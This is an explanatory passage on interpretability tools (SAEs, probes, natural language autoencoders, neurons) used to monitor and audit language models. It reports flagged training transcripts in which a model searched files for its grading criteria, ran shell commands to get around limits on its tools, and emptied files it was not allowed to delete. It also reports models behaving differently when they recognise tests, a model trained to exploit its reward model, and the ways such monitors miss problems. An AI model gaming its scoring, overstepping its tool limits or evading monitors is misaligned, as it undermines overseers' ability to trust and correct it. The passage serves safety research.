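Anthropic worked this way when it monitored the training of Claude Mythos Preview. The system card of April 2026 describes the procedure:

1. The researchers listed concepts in advance, including deception, unsafe behaviour, distress, awareness of being tested, and reward hacking, which means earning a high training score in an unintended way.
2. An automated pipeline built pairs of contrasting examples, which the researchers used to find features that correspond to the concepts. They added other features that they had noticed while reading individual transcripts.
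3. They regularly sampled transcripts from post-training and recorded the highest activation of each feature in each transcript. They flagged a transcript if this value was in the 99th percentile relative to a reference sample.
4. A pipeline based on Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters. The researchers discarded clusters in which the feature was active for an uninteresting reason, such as a fictional character's scheming.
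5. They filtered the remaining clusters for concerning behaviour and read the worst ones themselves.

In one flagged transcript, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched the file system for information about how its task would be scored, eventually finding files with the grading criteria. In another, the model decided that its tools weren't sufficient for a task in a web browser, so it used the computer's application finder to run shell commands. Features for stealthy investigation and bypassing security were active as it did this.

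A third transcript revealed a bug in the training set-up. The task involved deleting files, but the model had no tool for this, so it emptied them instead. A feature for guilt and shame over wrongdoing was active while the model considered this workaround. The solution was valid, but Anthropic was concerned that training on it could teach the model to ignore restrictions it represents as moral.

Most flagged transcripts will usually be false alarms. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 transcripts contain a real problem and that one feature flags 80 of them. If it also flags about 1% of the others, or about 1,000 transcripts, only about 7% of the flagged transcripts contain the problem. This is far too unreliable for an automatic verdict, but reviewers would only have to read about 1% of the transcripts.

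False alarms also increase with the number of features monitored. If 50 features each independently flag a random 1% of ordinary transcripts, about 40% of the transcripts get at least one flag. With millions of features, nearly every transcript would. Monitoring therefore requires a short list of features, even when the whole dictionary has good labels.

The features on that list don't need to be perfect. The procedure uses only each feature's strongest activations, which tend to match its label best. If a feature has a second meaning, reviewers can discard the clusters it produces, though this takes some extra work. It doesn't matter how polysemantic the features outside the list are, because nobody is using them.

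Calculating a short list of features also takes much less computation. In the invented model, calculating one feature's activation takes 10,000 multiplications per token, so 50 features take 500,000. Calculating all 12 million takes 120 billion, about as many as running the model. The short list only reduces computation if the SAE can calculate each feature separately, as ReLU and JumpReLU designs do, whereas a TopK SAE has to compare all its features first.

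But a second meaning can also hide the behaviour the monitor is meant to detect. For example, a deception feature might reach 5 when the model deceives someone and 10 when a conversation is about poker. If 2% of the reference transcripts are about poker, the threshold will be close to 10, and the monitor will never flag deception. Reviewers see only flagged transcripts, so they wouldn't notice the failure.

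The card's account of the procedure doesn't include the size of the dictionary or an estimate of how many problems the procedure missed. The dictionary covered a single layer about two thirds of the way through the model. Anthropic trained the SAE on one version from post-training and ran its analyses on several early versions. Anthropic cautions that the behaviours it illustrates may not be representative of the final model.

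Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems that the monitor revealed, but it never used the activations directly as a training signal. Doing so could have taught the model to avoid activating the features without changing its behavior.

### Comparisons with simpler methods

The pairs of contrasting examples in the second step could also be used to train a linear probe, which needs no dictionary. The card doesn't compare the two methods, but other researchers have, and probes mostly performed better.

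In the study of harmful requests described earlier, Smith and colleagues initially expected the opposite. They thought a classifier that used only a few SAE features would be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training data, and so would cope better with unfamiliar prompts. They trained on about 4,000 prompts and tested on 3,850 from different sources, including new jailbreaks. Some test prompts only looked harmful, such as a request for synonyms of the key words in a dangerous instruction.

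The linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.999 (1 is perfect) on the new prompts. Fine-tuning the SAEs on conversations closed only about half of the gap between the SAE features and the probe. The probe on the original SAEs' full reconstruction scored 0.002 below the ordinary probe on familiar prompts, but 0.048 below it on the new ones. A developer who tested only on familiar prompts would have seen little sign that the reconstruction had lost anything.

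A better dictionary might not fix this, because an accidental pattern in the training data can also be a real concept with its own clean feature. For example, Smith and colleagues noticed that a feature for question marks separated their harmless training prompts from the harmful ones well, because only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected such differences before comparing the methods. Without this correction, even a perfect SAE would not have made a classifier more likely to rely on harmful intent than on punctuation.

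*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on a wider range of classification tasks. SAE features didn't consistently beat simple baselines, even when data was scarce or labels were wrong. SAEs helped find flaws in datasets, but methods without an SAE gave similar results, for instance reading the texts that most strongly activate a linear probe. One SAE feature predicted whether a sentence was grammatical about as accurately as a well-known dataset's own labels, which contained many errors.

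The same group wrote in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to performance on the tasks people care about. Newer designs had reduced the error at a given sparsity, but SAE probes still didn't consistently beat the baselines.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* cites positive results from studies that used SAE features to remove a bias from a classifier and to stop a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for text patterns, when labelled data were scarce. But it notes that each studied a single example in detail and that some compared SAEs with weak alternatives. Smith and colleagues also mention an Anthropic study of biology-related misuse in which SAE features had a slight advantage. Its classifier used the highest activation of each feature anywhere in the prompt, much as the Mythos Preview monitor does. Smith and colleagues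 gained little from this approach in their own task, and they note that it didn't consistently beat a more flexible kind of probe in tests by Kantamneni and colleagues.

Anthropic's investigation of Mythos Preview provides similar evidence. The researchers tested which vectors change how often the model takes destructive actions, such as deleting files without being asked. The candidates included SAE features, but the groups of vectors that the system card lists as having reliable effects represent emotions and character traits. Anthropic builds these vectors by contrasting sets of texts, without a dictionary.

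### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

After these results, Smith and colleagues announced in 2025 that their team at Google DeepMind would give basic SAE research a lower priority. They considered their own results disheartening but not enough on their own to justify the change, and were also influenced by other groups' negative results on probing, steering and removing knowledge from models. They argued that if SAEs were a major advance, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks on which SAEs beat simpler methods.

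In December 2025, Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and other members of the team described a broader change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They had stopped trying to completely reverse-engineer a network and would now choose problems that matter for safety, try the simplest methods first and measure progress on concrete tasks. They thought they had made significant tactical errors in 2024, when they judged SAEs mainly by the tradeoff between reconstruction and sparsity. Perfect reconstruction seemed unrealistic, and they couldn't say what anyone could do with an SAE whose error was smaller but still substantial.

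Their main example comes from Anthropic. In safety tests before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly dropped to zero because the model often recognised that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a vector for this awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. SAE features didn't do better than the best vector, which came from a single pair of contrasting prompts.

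Google DeepMind continued to release dictionaries, publishing Gemma Scope 2 less than three weeks after the post appeared. The post calls SAEs a powerful tool for discovering things that nobody has specified in advance. For example, SAEs revealed that a model represents whether it knows facts about a person or place. When researchers already know what they are looking for, the post recommends building a dataset instead.

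In a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader objected that this way of choosing projects steers people away from major scientific discoveries, whose uses are nearly impossible to predict. The team conceded that this might be true and that some researchers should keep doing open-ended work, but thought the field as a whole had too much of it because researchers find it appealing.

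### Anthropic's priorities in December 2026

Anthropic made a similar change a year later. According to Lindsey (2026), *Interpretability team priorities update*, its interpretability team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable parts, but over the previous year had moved towards research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

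One reason is that models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitors that read only text may miss more as a result, so inspecting activations directly becomes more urgent. Anthropic also needs to explain particular incidents, including attacks by its models on real computer systems. It raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in the September card for Mythos 5.1, partly because of such incidents.

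These reasons make interpretability in general more important, but they don't favour complete dictionaries, because an investigator who wants to know what the model was representing at a particular moment may need only a few informative features. In the credentials session described earlier, features for persisting after failure and for trying a fallback method were active as the model escalated its search. Another feature, which responds to words such as "jackpot", became more active as the model made progress. Based on these features, Anthropic's researchers suggested that the drive to complete the task had outweighed the model's assessment of the risk.

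Anthropic researchers continued some work on dictionaries in 2026. In May, they studied how to use features' connections to later parts of the network to predict which features will steer a model. The June issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) introduced a variant called the turn-averaged SAE and described SAEs as a valuable tool.

### Should researchers keep scaling dictionaries?

The best argument for larger dictionaries is that they might reveal problems nobody has thought of. A probe can find only what someone has labelled, and a small dictionary leaves out most rare concepts. Peng and colleagues' recovery principle suggests that a larger dictionary will mostly keep the good features of a smaller one and add rarer ones. SAEs have already helped researchers uncover a goal that others had deliberately hidden in a model. Such discoveries don't require every feature to have a reliable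 label, because researchers can test each finding in other ways.

Some faults of current dictionaries also look fixable. Smith and colleagues changed the sparsity penalty to fall more heavily on very frequent features. This removed most of those features with only a small increase in reconstruction error, although some of the lost features may have been useful. They see Matryoshka SAEs as another sign of progress, and say it is extremely hard to tell in advance which faults are fundamental.

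Much of the case against scaling rests on measurements showing that part of the reconstruction error hardly shrinks as dictionaries grow, and that absorption gets worse in most designs. A 2024 post on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's research site, warned that an SAE's loss is imperfectly related to the usefulness of its features, and that the relationship may break down at large scale. Developers who use the loss to plan a very large training run could therefore spend a great deal on a dictionary that is no more useful than a smaller one.

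Even a complete and correct list of features would leave much of the model unexplained, including how features at different layers interact. Nanda and colleagues add that networks often compensate when someone switches off a component, which makes its role hard to measure. Current models also work over many steps, calling tools and reading the results, so the explanation for an action may be spread over a long session.

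Scaling the present designs therefore looks like a poor way to reach full interpretability. Labelling is affordable, but more labels won't recover what the reconstruction leaves out or give a polysemantic feature a single meaning. Larger dictionaries could still be worthwhile for discovery. Researchers could test this by hiding unwanted behaviours in a set of models and giving auditors dictionaries of different sizes, while a control group spends the same budget on simpler methods. If the auditors with the largest dictionaries found more of the hidden behaviours than both the control group and the auditors with smaller dictionaries, that would be a good reason to keep scaling.

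## Do methods without a dictionary avoid the problem?

Researchers can also study activations without training a dictionary. They can have a language model describe an activation in English, examine the network's own neurons, or train a probe to detect one concept. These methods replace features with descriptions, neurons or probes, each of which also needs a single, stable meaning that someone can check.

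### Activations turned into English

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) rebuilds each activation from a code, as an SAE does, but its code is a few short paragraphs of English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, made NLAs at Anthropic from two copies of the model they wanted to study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation in the place where a word's vector would normally go, and writes a description. The other, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one under study. It reads the description and outputs a vector. Training works like this:

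1. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and writes down what a model might be thinking about at the end of each. The verbaliser learns to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce activations from the summaries.
2. The verbaliser describes new activations, and the reconstructor turns the descriptions back into vectors.
3. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that bring the rebuilt vector close to the original. The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions to reduce the remaining distance.

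Explained variance was 0.3 to 0.4 after the first step and 0.6 to 0.8 by the end.

The reward depends only on the distance between two vectors, so the text doesn't have to be true or even readable. In some early runs without the first step, the text became garbled while reconstruction improved. With that step and a penalty for drifting from the original writing style, the words seem to keep their ordinary meanings. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse, which would be unlikely if the two copies had developed a private code.

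### What the audits found

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA's descriptions mentioned the language well before the model wrote any of it, and often before anything in the prompt gave a plausible reason to. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and later found such examples. They found it hard to think of a question they could have asked with a supervised method that would have revealed this.

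NLAs also indicated that models often recognise a test without mentioning it. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the descriptions showed signs of this on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in less than 1% of real conversations. Nobody can observe what the model believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the descriptions by changing the conditions. Making the test prompts more realistic tended to lower the rate, and adding a vector for test awareness raised it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) object that these checks don't show that the model believes it is being tested, because a state representing artificial-looking prompts would respond the same way.

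In another test, AI agents investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit known errors in the model that scores its answers. Agents with an NLA identified this motive 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. An SAE trained on the same kind of generic text had features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the motive. The NLA had an advantage because it started as a copy of the misaligned model and so already contained knowledge of the motive. Its success also depended on the layer, since explanations from NLAs trained on a later layer didn't mention the motive.

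Researchers have sometimes used SAEs to check an NLA. In one case, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's output suggested that the model had worked out the answer in advance. SAE features supported this, since a feature for "ends with 91" was active while the model was still reading the problem.

### Invented details

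An English sentence usually has one clear meaning, but it can be false. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* cites Anthropic's figures that the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims about the text were right 64% of the time for themes, 28% for named entities and 24% for details. At those rates, a description with three claims about themes, two about entities and five about details would contain about four true claims out of ten.

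Readers can check these claims against the text, unlike claims about the model's reasoning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the descriptions for themes and give more weight to claims that recur on neighbouring tokens, because those claims are more often true.

Good reconstruction doesn't show that a description is true. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* trained one natural language autoencoder (NLA) on Qwen2.5-7B in the usual way and another starting from summaries that Claude had deliberately made false. The second explained 68% of the variance, against 70% for the first, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. One likely reason is that even the false summaries nearly always quoted the last words of the text correctly. An NLA whose initial summaries covered only the last token explained 67% of the variance.

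Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, used an NLA's own reconstructor to test which of two descriptions fits an activation better. The activation's own description fit better than descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons, but it fit better than versions with one claim changed to something false only 60.2% of the time. With 35 cases, that is about one and a half standard errors above guessing. This result may understate what the reconstructor can do, because the test assumes the original description is true. If the original claim was already false, replacing it with another false claim shouldn't make much difference. Even so, the result supports Šekrst and Geld's argument that a description can identify an activation without correctly explaining what the activation does.

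Further training can reduce the errors. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) added a short final training stage in which Claude rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. Accuracy improved substantially, but the NLA became less sensitive to concepts the researchers had added to the activations. When they used such a penalty throughout training, false claims decreased mainly because the descriptions became vaguer.

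Their results also show that a better reconstruction score doesn't always mean a more useful NLA. With longer training, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions revealed less about how the model had solved maths problems and when a passage was written. SAEs have the same weakness, since their loss doesn't measure meaning either.

NLAs are also expensive to run. Each description takes about 500 tokens, which would cost 2 cents at the price of Claude Fable 5.2, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would cost about $200. SAEs avoid this repeated expense because a developer pays to label each feature only once.

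To reduce computation, Bazzani and Mossing averaged the activations over several tokens before describing them. Averaging helped reveal when a model had invented a result, because that signal was spread over the whole invented passage. But it made a secret word harder to recover, because the signal for the word was strongest at a single point.

An NLA can keep working after a small change to the model. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports little loss of explained variance on lightly fine-tuned versions. But the experiment with false summaries showed that explained variance can't be used to confirm that the descriptions are still true.

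### Are neurons cleaner than researchers thought?

Researchers turned to SAEs largely because they couldn't find a single meaning for most neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that neurons are much easier to interpret than the field had concluded. Cammarata had helped find a well-known example of superposition in the image model InceptionV1, where the network seemed to spread a car detector over unrelated dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination.

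According to the essay, InceptionV1's late layers are confusing mainly because of its architecture. In a version with newer architectural improvements but the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, rather than neurons that combined unrelated things.

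For the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata treats the positive and negative ends of a neuron's range separately, and estimates that about 90% of these ends have one main job, 7% have two related jobs and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Some neurons only appear to mix meanings because they extend one meaning step by step. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy" and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. Cammarata warns that the percentages are rough and depend on how many weak activations are counted and what is considered a single thing.

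A more systematic Goodfire study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), followed in November. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on each pass through the model raised the loss by only 2.9%. In a layer with 10,000 neurons, that would leave 780 to interpret on each token, still more than the L0 of most SAEs.

The group then traced which earlier neurons activate each neuron and which later ones use its output. They sorted each neuron's activations into modes, each with its own role in the computation. Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of the effect, while others had several. For example, a neuron for Colorado has a rare tornado mode. The researchers acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

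AI agents wrote descriptions of the neurons, which did well in three tests:

- A judge using the descriptions distinguished activating passages from random text with 95% accuracy.
- Activations predicted from the descriptions repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching a neuron off.
- Text written from the descriptions activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

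The first test is fairly easy to pass, because random text rarely resembles the passages that activate a neuron. A description that lists two modes could also pass it, as with Socrates and Los Angeles. The other two tests are harder, but they don't establish a single meaning either. Tigges and colleagues care mainly about a neuron's role in the computation, and less about whether the texts that activate it are similar. A neuron with one mode may therefore still fail the usual test for a monosemantic feature.

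A neuron's effect can be more consistent than the inputs that activate it. In Llama 3.1 8B, one neuron adds "John" to the model's output both when a prompt is about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and when it asks who wrote the fourth Gospel. An existing automated description of this neuron, based on what activates it, doesn't mention John. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

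Neurons are part of the model, so analyzing them instead of SAE features introduces no reconstruction error and doesn't require training a second network whose features vary with the random seed.

### Criticism of the neuron studies

In the LessWrong post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises Goodfire's work but argues that its conclusions depend heavily on the text used to test the neurons. Interpretability matters most when a model does something unexpected, so an explanation should also work on unfamiliar inputs. The author suggests testing on gibberish, system prompts, jailbreaks, tokens that trigger strange behaviour, and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. They also propose comparing each explanation with what someone could predict from the prompt alone.

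This is a reasonable objection to using the results for safety, because a neuron could have one mode in ordinary text and another that appears only during an attack. SAE features have the same weakness, but Goodfire's stronger claim, that networks are already clean, needs evidence from a wider range of inputs. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in Cammarata's work during talks about a possible acquisition of Goodfire or a partnership.

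Interpretable neurons would weaken a main reason for using SAEs, but they wouldn't rule out superposition. Each neuron adds its own vector to the residual stream, and a large model has far more neurons than the stream has dimensions. The vectors therefore can't all be perpendicular, even if every neuron has a single meaning. A researcher who wants to interpret the residual stream still needs a way to separate overlapping signals.

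### Probes for known concepts

A linear probe calculates one score from an activation x:

score = w · x + c

Training adjusts the weights w and the offset c so that labelled examples of the concept score higher than other examples. The researcher chooses the concept in advance, so nobody has to work out afterwards what the score is meant to represent. A probe is also easier to test than a feature or an NLA description, because researchers can measure its error rate directly on new labelled examples.

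But despite its label, the probe may rely on an accidental pattern, such as the question marks in Smith and colleagues' harmless prompts, instead of the intended concept. The meaning of its score can also change with context, as it did when Lampinen and colleagues' factuality direction reversed during a conversation. Researchers can detect such failures only if their test examples include the relevant situations.

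A probe needs about as much computation per token as a single SAE feature, so the main work is collecting the labels. When labels are unavailable, neurons can sometimes replace a probe. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected neurons without using labels and found that these neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search. Classifiers trained on labelled examples usually did better than the neurons.

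Developers can only build probes for concepts they have already thought of. Before the Opus 4.6 audit, they would have had little reason to build one for whether the model thinks an English-speaking user is really Russian.

Researchers can also train a language model to answer questions about activations, which lets one tool cover many concepts. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could change the scores by about 10%. A question also gives the model a hint, which it can use to produce a plausible answer that isn't based on the activations.

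### How the methods compare

| Method | Can it find unknown concepts? | How can researchers check it? | Main cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | Yes, if they have a feature | Test features on new text and by changing their strength | Training and labelling a dictionary | Features with mixed meanings or missed cases |
| NLA | Yes, if the description mentions them | Compare claims with the text, and test the rest by other methods | Training two copies of the model and writing hundreds of tokens per activation | Invented details |
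| Neurons | Yes, if a neuron responds to them | Test descriptions and trace connections | Describing the neurons | Overlooked modes and unclear weak activations |
| Probe | No | Test on new labelled examples | Collecting labels | Detecting something that merely accompanies the concept |

Because these methods make different errors, researchers can use one to follow up on another. If an NLA's output suggests that a model has misidentified a user's native language, they can collect labelled conversations and train a probe to detect that mistake. They can then run the probe on millions of transcripts, which would take far too much compute with an NLA.
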